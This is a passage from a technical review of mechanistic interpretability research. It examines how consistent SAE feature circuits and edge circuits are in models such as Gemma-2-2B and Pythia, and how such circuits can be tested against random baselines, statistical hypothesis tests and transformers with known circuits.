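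The removal results are still informative, because removing 226 features affected their tasks about as much as removing 2,242 neurons. Necessity was between 0.57 and 0.75 for addition, CopyColors and the two science tasks. It was close to 0 for logical expressions, where the model chose between two answers and was right 51 per cent of the time, so it had almost no accuracy above chance to lose. Necessity was also close to 0 for the name task, although the model solves it perfectly.

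Removing a task's own feature circuit eliminated all of the accuracy on addition and between 55 and 72 per cent of the accuracy on CopyColors and the science tasks. Removing another task's circuit eliminated 26 to 31 per cent of the accuracy on these four tasks. The gap between the two losses averages 28.3 per cent across all six tasks, but two of them have no gap, so the average for the other four is about 42 per cent.

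The specificity gap does not control for circuit size. The neuron circuits in Gemma-2-2B range from about 170 neurons for ARC Challenge to about 6,900 for CopyColors, and removing thousands of neurons can harm even an unrelated task. The gap may therefore be too low for tasks with small circuits and too high for those with large ones. Comparing each circuit with other tasks' circuits of equal size would avoid this problem.

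### A task with a different answer on every prompt

The name task shows that a consensus circuit can miss the features that produce the answer. The consensus circuit for this task contains 256 features, and when Li and Subramani removed them all, the model still chose the right name on every prompt. But when they removed each example's own top 10 per cent of features, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of between 160,000 and nearly 500 million (12 to 20 nats of log-probability). Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

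The two removals are not quite comparable, because each example's own set has at least four times as many features as the consensus circuit. Removing the same number of random features would show how much of the damage comes from the number alone. The error terms stayed in place both times, so they were not enough to supply the name without the features. The conclusion also agrees with *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, whose circuit for the same task contained many features for individual names.

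The number of features in a circuit depends on whether we count those needed for one prompt, those shared across prompts, or those needed to handle every prompt. Suppose a task uses 20 names, each prompt contains two of them, and the model has one feature per name and five features for the template. Each prompt then needs seven features. The five template features appear in every example's circuit, but each name feature appears in only a tenth of the circuits, so the consensus circuit at $P = 50\%$ has five features. A circuit that works for every prompt needs all 25.

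For subject-verb agreement, which was not among the six tasks, the counts should be closer together. A feature for plural subjects changes between the two sentences of every pair, so it can appear in every example's circuit. A single count per concept makes sense when the same few distinctions determine every answer. When many different words could be the answer, researchers would have to report how many features one example uses, how many recur and how many the whole task requires. Li and Subramani suggest that a circuit might be better defined as a "soft" or "fuzzy" set that varies between inputs.

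Even a feature that recurs can have a different effect each time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same features from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the logits changed. In one task, a random sequence of words is repeated, and the model has to copy the word that followed it the first time. Only four or five features, depending on the type of SAE, were consistently associated with this task across prompts. Most features for tasks of this kind had no consistent effect on the output, as expected if they help the model copy a word but do not determine which word.

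The type of SAE also changed the number of features. On a task that requires applying a made-up rule from the prompt, Hoang and colleagues found 78 features with the traditional design and 20 to 22 with two newer ones, although all three SAEs had the same width. These numbers count features associated with the task, not features in a tested circuit.

### Agreement between attribution methods

Li and Subramani ran their experiments with both EAP-IG and RelP, which use gradients in different ways to estimate each node's effect. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of nodes the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of the circuits. For the same task, circuits from the two methods had an average overlap of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. If the circuits were the same size, they would share about 37 per cent of their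 components or 28 per cent of their neurons.

By comparison, the EAP-IG component circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered the set of components more than changing the task did. One reason is that EAP-IG tends to favour MLP blocks, while RelP gives more weight to attention heads in some models. Another may be that EAP-IG averages gradients along a path between the two inputs, whereas Li and Subramani computed RelP's gradients only on the altered input. As in the earlier example $\min(1, a + b)$, restoring a node can have a different effect from removing it.

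For SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani report correlations between the two methods' measurements of circuit properties: 0.92 for reuse, 0.73 for necessity and 0.87 for the specificity gap. These correlations do not measure whether the methods select the same features, since both could find a reuse of 20 per cent on a task and have no features in common.

The nested masks in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* provide some evidence about which features a method selects. Methods that rank nodes by a fixed score always produce nested circuits, because lowering the threshold can only add nodes. Mask training selects the whole set again in each run, so the ten runs could have produced unrelated circuits. But if two features are interchangeable, runs with the same sentences and starting values might all select the same one.

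### Wider and retrained dictionaries

Feature splitting might cause low reuse, since more specific features each appear on fewer examples. To check this, Li and Subramani used SAEs about four times as wide, with 1.7 million features in total, on the three tasks with the highest reuse. Reuse stayed the same for CopyColors and the name task and fell slightly for addition. Splitting between these two widths therefore explains little of the inconsistency, although the smaller SAEs may already contain split features.

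Retraining an SAE can change its features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired each SAE's features one to one with those of the reference, once by the vectors that detect each feature and once by the vectors that write it back. They counted a feature as recovered if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7.

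| SAE type, Gemma-2-2B | 5 million tokens | 25 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

The smaller training sets had much less effect on the SAEs' performance. Reconstructions from SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as those from SAEs trained on 500 million. On the SAEBench test that removes the top features for one class and checks the other classes, even SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored close to the reference. Two dictionaries can therefore perform similarly well on this removal test without containing the same features.

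The two pairings matched features to the same partner much more often than the matches met the similarity threshold. With BatchTopK and 5 million tokens, the pairings agreed for 67 per cent of features, but some of these matched features had different meanings. In one weakly aligned ReLU pair, one feature responded to the word "average" and the other to mathematical formatting. A feature's label in one circuit may therefore be wrong for its match in another dictionary.

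The recovery rates would be easier to judge if compared with the rate for two SAEs trained on the full data with different random starting values. That rate is probably below 100 per cent, because Paulo and Belrose found that even SAEs trained on the same data learn substantially different features.

Feature circuits may be more stable than whole dictionaries because they contain features with large effects. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. Features that tended to reappear carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features had weak individual effects and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

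Groups of unstable features can still represent the same information in different SAEs. Suppose a concept occupies a plane, and one SAE covers it with two perpendicular features. Another SAE might use a pair rotated by 45 degrees, each with an absolute cosine similarity of 0.71 to both of the original features. A circuit might need two features with either SAE, so its size could be reproducible even though neither feature would have a clear counterpart in the other SAE.

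Features with similar directions may not have similar effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) studies matched pairs of individual features, rather than circuits, in the image model DINOv2. It recommends reporting how many pairs have the same effect on the output when removed, as well as how many have a high cosine similarity. The share of pairs with the same effect was higher in layer 11 than in layer 6.

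### Different inputs for the same task

A change in the circuit does not prove that the model has changed its method. Makou and colleagues tested this with circuits made of edges between attention heads and MLP blocks rather than SAE features. In their main task, the model had to copy the word that followed a repeated sequence. They divided the words into four bands by frequency in the training data, added a mixed condition, and drew three sets of prompts for each of the five conditions. They then ran the ACDC pruning algorithm on five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

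| Model | Overlap within a condition | Overlap between conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Most of the variation between circuits appeared even when word frequency stayed the same. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same frequency band had an overlap of 0.385, so circuits of equal size would share about 56 per cent of their edges. Using words from another band lowered the overlap by only 0.019.

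Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences between the circuits mattered. The edges found in only one condition were not enough to perform the task. When added to the edges common to all five conditions, they improved accuracy in the other conditions by 81 to 97 per cent of the amount they improved it in their own. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The circuits therefore seem to be different samples from one mechanism with many interchangeable connections.

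Some circuits transferred better than others. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1 per cent accurate on more common words, but circuits found with common words were only 71.7 per cent accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rare words. In subject-verb agreement, where the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, transfer from common to rare words was mostly better than the reverse. The agreement circuits again differed in structure but transferred broadly.

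The method can detect real differences. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to give a memorized answer after another. Removing components confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the model, and the circuits for the two rules differed in both edges and performance.

Low reuse of SAE features could mean either that different examples need different features or that the features are interchangeable. In the name task, different examples probably need different features because their answers differ. On the science questions, where reuse is only 2 to 5 per cent, the features might instead be interchangeable. Researchers could test this by keeping only the features selected on one question and checking whether the model can answer others. Makou and colleagues leave open whether feature circuits are interchangeable in the same way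 as their edge circuits.

### One circuit for several gender tasks

Circuits can also transfer between tasks that researchers want to keep apart. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) studied how language models infer gender from pronouns, names, words such as "sister", and stereotypes, such as those about nurses. They used EAP-IG to find circuits of edges and, for each task, kept the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

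In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for completing sentences like "The nurse identifies as" with "female" had a faithfulness of 1.0 on sentences like "She identifies as". The pronoun task's own circuit only had to reach 0.8, so the stereotype circuit can score higher on pronouns without better describing how the model handles them. The stereotype circuit may simply be larger. Comparing circuits of equal size would control for this. The two tasks also have the same possible answers, so they could share the later steps that produce "male" or "female" even if the earlier steps differ.

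Circuits for predicting a gender word averaged 77.2 per cent faithfulness on tasks of that type and 72.9 per cent on tasks that required a pronoun. The small difference suggests that many of the selected edges are useful for both types of answer. But a circuit that works for both may still contain parts that only one needs, and a test that keeps the whole circuit cannot identify them.

Veloso and Schütze therefore also removed individual neurons. Removing those most important for gender stereotypes sharply reduced the models' ability to predict factual gender, such as matching "woman" with "she". Shan and Mueller had more success with SAE features in Gemma-2-9B. However, the two studies used different models and tasks, so we cannot conclude from them whether features separate stereotypes from factual gender better than neurons do.

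## Tests against random baselines and known answers

Researchers who find a circuit by training a mask optimize much the same performance score that they later report as evidence for the circuit. With 1,000 candidate nodes there are $2^{1000}$ possible sets, and some may score well only because everything else is ablated. To check for this, researchers compare circuits with random sets of nodes, search for circuits behind behaviours the model does not have, and test their methods on models whose circuits they already know.

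### How a high-scoring circuit can be wrong

Suppose three nodes determine the logit difference on a simple prompt such as "The teachers". Node $r$ detects the subject's grammatical number and adds 2. Node $p$ detects the grammatical number of the noun nearest the verb and also adds 2, but node $q$ always cancels $p$, so it subtracts 2. The full model's logit difference is 2.

A circuit containing only $p$ also has a logit difference of 2, so its faithfulness is 1. Without $p$, the other two nodes add up to 0, so the circuit's completeness is also perfect. But after "The secretaries near the car", $p$ favours the singular verb, and the circuit gives the wrong answer while the full model is still right. Training a mask on simple sentences wouldn't favour $r$ over $p$. Ranking nodes by their effects would keep all three, because ablating any one of them changes the logit difference by 2.

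Real networks seem to offer masks many such choices. Earlier researchers found masks that made even networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks. This result differs from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which states that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that can learn a task well, because those subnetworks still need their weights trained.

### Learned masks in weight-sparse transformers

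*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* used learned masks to find small circuits in models trained to have mostly zero weights. A researcher repeated this work with models trained on simple stories, using three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. The mask set all nodes outside the circuit to zero. On the two pronoun tasks, the weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model, as in the original work. On the punctuation task, only two of the weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than the ordinary model.

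Several checks suggested that the circuits did not show how the models worked, even though they looked interpretable. In the simplest check, a nonsense task, the mask had to make the model predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough to give the target word a typical probability above 95 per cent. The nonsense task was harder than the real "he" or "she" task, which needed about 10 nodes, but a 30-node circuit could still easily be mistaken for a discovery.

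This result weakens the original work's argument that ablation should lower a circuit's performance much more often than raise it. That may be true of a typical set of nodes, but a search is meant to find the unusual sets whose ablation raises performance.

In other cases the circuit did a real task by a different method from the full model. The full model relied on an attention head that attended strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit had no nodes for choosing where to attend, so the head spread its attention evenly over all tokens. The circuit still worked because it kept only nodes that were active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere.

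Some nodes also responded to different things in the circuit than in the original model. In one circuit for the two-name task, a node at the last token detected the gender of the first name and promoted the matching pronoun. In the original model, the same node's activation did not depend on the first name. In another circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, but it did not do so in the original model. Labelling these nodes from their activations in the circuit would have given a wrong account of the model.

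The researcher also used the two-name task to test how circuits generalize. The right pronoun matches the first name, but the prompts used to train the mask always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. The researcher trained 100 masks with different starting values and data orders, and 77 reached a low enough error. On prompts with two names of the same gender, many of these 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near 0, while the original model gave it 0.81 on average. They failed in the same way as node $p$ in the example above, and whether a circuit did so depended on the random seed.

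Normalization gave the masks another shortcut. Suppose the full model's final vector has length 10 and a component of 3 in the direction that promotes the right word. If a circuit's final vector has length 1 and a component of 0.3 in that direction, normalization scales both components to the same size, although the circuit supplies only a tenth of the original contribution. When the researcher fixed the normalization divisors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalized better to names of the same gender in the larger model tested, but worse in the smaller one.

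One reader had seen similar problems in other work and suggested ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, instead of all of them. In the three-node example, keeping $p$ and $q$ while ablating $r$ gives 0, so this test rejects the circuit that contains only $p$. However, it also rejects the circuit that contains only $r$, because ablating $p$ but keeping $q$ also gives 0. To pass, a circuit would have to include the two nodes that cancel. The reader also warned that an unrestricted adversarial search can make a correct circuit fail by exploiting random noise.

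The researcher had also checked how many of the full model's 20 most important nodes each circuit contained. All the circuits scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on almost all inputs and may only have kept activations in their normal range, so their absence was not clear evidence that a circuit was wrong.

### Whether masks on SAE features have the same problem

The nodes in these experiments were single coordinates of small models' activations, not SAE features, so the results do not show that the feature circuits in Gemma 9B are wrong. The researcher also used zero ablation throughout and later thought mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 more nodes for the simplest task.

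*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* uses mean ablation and trains its masks to match the full model, so training does not reward a mask for creating a behaviour that the model lacks. Training can still select $p$ over $r$, since both reproduce the full model's output on the training sentences. A dictionary also has many more features than a layer has neurons, so there are more possible sets to select from.

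Two results from the Gemma project are evidence against this kind of failure. Ablating random subsets of the agreement circuit had similar effects in the circuit and in the full model, and the circuit for Python dictionaries correctly predicted a mistake by the full model on a new kind of prompt. A nonsense task would be an easy additional control. If a mask over SAE features needed 20 features for a real task and thousands for a nonsense one, the search alone would be unlikely to explain the small circuit.

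### Hypothesis tests for circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for three properties of an ideal circuit. Their circuits consist of edges between attention heads and MLP blocks. In each test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has the property, so a circuit passes if the test does not reject that hypothesis.

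The equivalence test asks whether the circuit and the model are equally likely to outperform each other. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's on a random input, the null hypothesis is

$$\left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < \epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the circuit passes if it does better than the model on between 40 and 60 per cent of inputs. The size of the differences doesn't affect the result, so a circuit that is 5 logits too high on half the sentences and 5 too low on the rest would pass, while one that is slightly worse on every sentence would fail.

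The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the score of the rest of the model, called the complement, still varies with the full model's score across inputs. The null hypothesis is that the two scores are statistically independent. A circuit can pass even if the complement still performs the task. If the complement gave the right answer by exactly the same margin on every input, its score would be constant and therefore independent of the full model's score.

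The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. For an edge $e$ in circuit $C$, let $\delta(e, C)$ be the average absolute change in the score when the edge is removed. Shi and colleagues needed to know how large this change is for an edge that does nothing, so they added a random path to the circuit and removed one of its new edges. If $C^I$ is the enlarged circuit and $e^I$ the added edge, the null hypothesis is

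$$P\big(\delta(e, C) > \delta(e^I, C^I)\big) > 0.9.$$

An edge is unnecessary if removing it does not have a clearly larger effect than removing a randomly added edge. The circuit fails the test if any of its edges is unnecessary, after correcting for the number of edges tested.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence (compiled model) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
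| Proportion of "x" (compiled model) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variable names in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names (Mary and John) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The first two circuits come from models compiled from known programs, so their success is evidence that the tests work. The last two are the only ones from GPT-2 small, and they failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges in the years circuit and about a fifth of those in the name circuit with little effect on faithfulness. They did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the ideal, so a pass could mean that there was too little data to detect one.

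Two less demanding tests compare a circuit with 100 random circuits. All four circuits found in trained models were much more faithful than random ones. The two from GPT-2 small also beat random circuits that contained 90 per cent of the model's edges. Beating such large circuits is easier than it sounds, because if a task depends on 50 particular edges, a random circuit that keeps each edge with probability 0.9 will keep all 50 only 0.5 per cent of the time.

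Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random edges from outside it. But when the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, removing the circuit for Python documentation no longer did more damage than removing a random set. In GPT-2 small, replacing the circuit's values with those from another prompt did more harm than replacing every value in the model, but this did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

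About 1,900 of the 590,000 candidate SAE features in Pythia-70M are active on a typical token, so a random set of 100 would contain at least one active feature on only about 28 per cent of tokens. Almost any circuit would beat such a set. A fairer random set would contain features that are active on the same sentences about as often and as strongly as those in the circuit.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the minimality criterion by distinguishing a weak form, in which the circuit has at least one component whose removal breaks it, from a stronger form, in which removing any single component breaks it. Even the stronger form does not guarantee that the circuit is the smallest possible. In the three-node example, removing any one node from the full set changes the output from 2 to 0 or 4, but removing both $p$ and $q$ leaves it at 2.

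*Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests combinations of edges. It trains a model further so that fewer edges carry a behaviour, which left 19 circuits of up to 13 edges each, small enough to test every subset. A separate experiment on the name task swapped the information about which name to avoid. In the condensed circuit, the answer changed as predicted in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for a random set of equal size. In the unmodified model the figure was 64.5 per cent, so the extra training changes the model as well as making its circuit easier to check.

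### Transformers with known circuits

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers trained to implement known circuits, so researchers can check the circuit a search method finds edge by edge. Yin and colleagues tested their regression method, CircuitLasso, on 16 of the synthetic models and on a model for the name task. They compared it with edge attribution patching (EAP) and EAP-IG, and counted both missed and spurious edges as errors.

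| Method | Errors, all 17 models | Missed edges, 16 models | Spurious edges, 16 models | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 2.2 | 0.85 | 33.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 1.65 | 0.54 | 49.1 s |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 1.90 | 0.44 | 16.3 s |

CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP-IG and three times as fast. The two methods made the same number of errors on 11 of the 16 synthetic models. A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso reduced the average to 2.84 errors but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

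However, none of the methods recovered the circuits well. The 16 synthetic circuits have only 53 edges in total, an average of 3.3 each, so EAP-IG missed half of the edges and CircuitLasso missed 57 per cent. A method that returned no edges would make 3.3 errors per model, compared with 2.2 for EAP-IG and 2.3 for CircuitLasso. Judging from the averages, EAP made about 12 errors on the name task, the most realistic of the 17, and the other two methods made about 16 each.

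Mueller and colleagues trained a model with a known circuit for the name task. They measured the probability that a method ranks an edge in the circuit above an edge outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. The best version of EAP-IG scored 0.81, a learned mask 0.74 and random scores 0.44. Measuring the exact effect of each edge scored only 0.28, although the same method gave almost perfectly faithful circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small. They used fewer examples for this slow method, and they note that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of removing several.

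These tests can show that a method fails even when a small, correct circuit exists, but they cannot show how well it would do in a large language model, which was not trained to implement a circuit designed by a researcher and may have many interchangeable routes to the same output. The InterpBench tests also use attention heads and MLP blocks, so they do not measure whether a method selects the right SAE features.

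### Features with known directions

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests the features themselves, using a toy model that compresses 32 input features into 8 dimensions. The model represented 22 of them and dropped the other 10. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the compressed activations and matched each true feature to the SAE feature with the most similar direction, ignoring sign. Researchers often treat a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 as a successful recovery.

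A similar direction does not guarantee that the SAE feature activates when it should. Cosine similarity tests only the vector that the SAE feature adds to the reconstruction, not the vector that detects the true feature. Bal therefore presented each true feature alone and checked whether its match activated. If the match did not activate, ablating it could have no effect, and Bal calls such a match causally inert.

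In the first experiment, 2 of 22 matches (9 per cent) were inert in a good SAE with 4 active features per input, compared with 17 of 22 (77 per cent) in a degraded SAE with 13. Bal's abstract describes these 17 as having passed the 0.90 threshold, but the paper identifies only one that did, with a similarity of 0.92. Training runs with the degraded setting recovered only about 11 per cent of the 22 features on average, so most of the 17 were probably poor matches to begin with.

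A second run, with the sources of randomness fixed, gave a clearer comparison. In the degraded SAE, 3 of the 18 matches above the threshold were inert (17 per cent). In the good SAE, 2 of 22 were again inert, and both had similarities above 0.999, so they were not borderline cases.

All five inert matches in the second run had the same cause. In each case, the toy model had stored two features in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had learned a single feature for that line. An SAE feature can only have a positive activation, so it activated for one of the two and never for the other. Forcing the SAE feature to a negative value still produced the other feature strongly. An experimenter could therefore control a concept through an SAE feature that never activates when the concept is present.

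Identifying a circuit's features by their directions or labels alone is therefore risky. The risk is smaller for circuits chosen by attribution, because a feature that never activates gets a score of 0. Features that match a concept but never activate can still cause problems in these circuits, since the SAE must represent the concept through other features or leave it in the error term.

The percentages do not transfer to large models. They come from one toy model with one training run per SAE, and Bal tested each feature alone. Bal also examined one layer of a published SAE for GPT-2 small using 83 concepts. The concepts' true directions were not known, so Bal estimated each one from 16 prompts and lowered the threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts had a matching feature, and one of those features was inert. With only seven matches, the true rate of inert matches could be from under 1 to about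 58 per cent. One SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. This might reflect a real feature or poor estimates of the directions.

### SAE features and neurons for known variables

Researchers can also test SAE features in real language models by writing down the steps a model might use and checking whether the features represent them. For example, adding 17 and 25 involves carrying a one from the units to the tens. Mueller and colleagues take the activation of a set of features on "30+47", where nothing is carried, and insert it into a run on "17+25". If the features represent the carry and nothing else, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of swaps that give the predicted answer.

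They applied the same test to multiple-choice science questions, with one variable for the position of the right answer and another for its letter. A mask trained on the predicted answers selected the units from the residual stream. The table gives averages over layers for Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Units | Letter, Gemma | Letter, Llama | Position, Gemma | Position, Llama | Carry, Gemma | Carry, Llama |
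|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned for the variable | 88 | 88 | 76 | 74 | 31 | 54 |
| Neurons | 82 | 85 | 63 | 69 | 33 | 47 |
| Principal components | 78 | 84 | 64 | 72 | 32 | 37 |
| SAE features | 70 | 74 | 54 | 55 | 32 | 38 |

SAE features did worse than neurons on the science questions and no better on addition. The activations do contain the variables, at least for the science questions, because directions trained for each variable did well. The SAEs apparently either divided the information so that it was harder to swap one variable without disturbing others, or left part of it in the error term.

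The score does not depend on how many units the mask keeps, so neurons could score higher than features just because the mask keeps many more of them. The result therefore does not contradict the finding of Marks and colleagues that feature circuits are smaller than neuron circuits. The result also depends on whether the proposed steps are right. If Gemma adds numbers without carrying, no set of units can pass the test, and the low scores for addition would not be evidence about SAEs.

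### How few features a known task needs

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) measured how few features could be enough if researchers already knew the concepts. It studied the name task in GPT-2 small. Three attributes describe each sentence in this task: the name that should be the answer, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The paper's dictionary has one vector for each value of each attribute. For example, the vector for "Mary" as the answer is the average activation on sentences where Mary is the answer, minus the average on all sentences.

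To reconstruct an activation $\mathbf{a}$, they add the relevant vectors to the overall average $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$:

$$\mathbf{a} \approx \bar{\mathbf{a}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{answer}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{repeated}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{order}}.$$

The dictionary grows with the number of names, but only three features are active at once. With 20 names it has 20 + 20 + 2 = 42 features. To change the answer from Mary to Anna, the researchers subtracted one vector and added another. They compared this edit with replacing the whole activation with its value on a sentence about Anna. The model made the same prediction under both edits in more than 80 per cent of cases, for every attribute and every part of the circuit tested.

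Edits using SAE features needed more changes than the supervised edit and achieved less. For each prompt, Makelov and colleagues chose which SAE features to remove or add to bring the edited activation as close as possible to the target. With SAEs trained only on sentences from the name task, changing two, four or six features could reverse the order of the names but only slightly changed the answer. SAEs trained on ordinary text often needed 32 or more changes for a measurable effect, at least 16 times as many as the supervised edit, which makes one removal and one addition.

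As a random baseline, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on the name task with feature directions fixed at their random starting values. These SAEs did much worse than normal SAEs trained on the same sentences, so the normal ones had learned something useful for editing. But the random-direction SAEs did about as well as SAEs trained on ordinary text, whose directions were learned.

Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs extensively, and the SAEs date from early 2024, so newer dictionaries might need fewer changes. The algorithm also chose features by distance, not by their effect on the answer, and a search based on effects might have found smaller edits. The supervised dictionary is still a useful standard for the name task, because it can control the model with a much smaller set of directions. But researchers need SAEs for concepts whose attributes they do not already know, and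 a supervised dictionary cannot provide a standard for those.

The same SAEs also show two ways a feature count can mislead. SAEs trained on the name task tended to learn many more than two features for an attribute with only two values, such as the order of the names, and these features often had no clear meaning. When one attention head used both names, the SAEs learned clear features for the answer but few for the repeated name, even though both names affected the output about equally. The repeated name's vectors were slightly shorter, and when Makelov and colleagues scaled down the answer's vectors in the activations, the SAEs learned more features for the repeated name.
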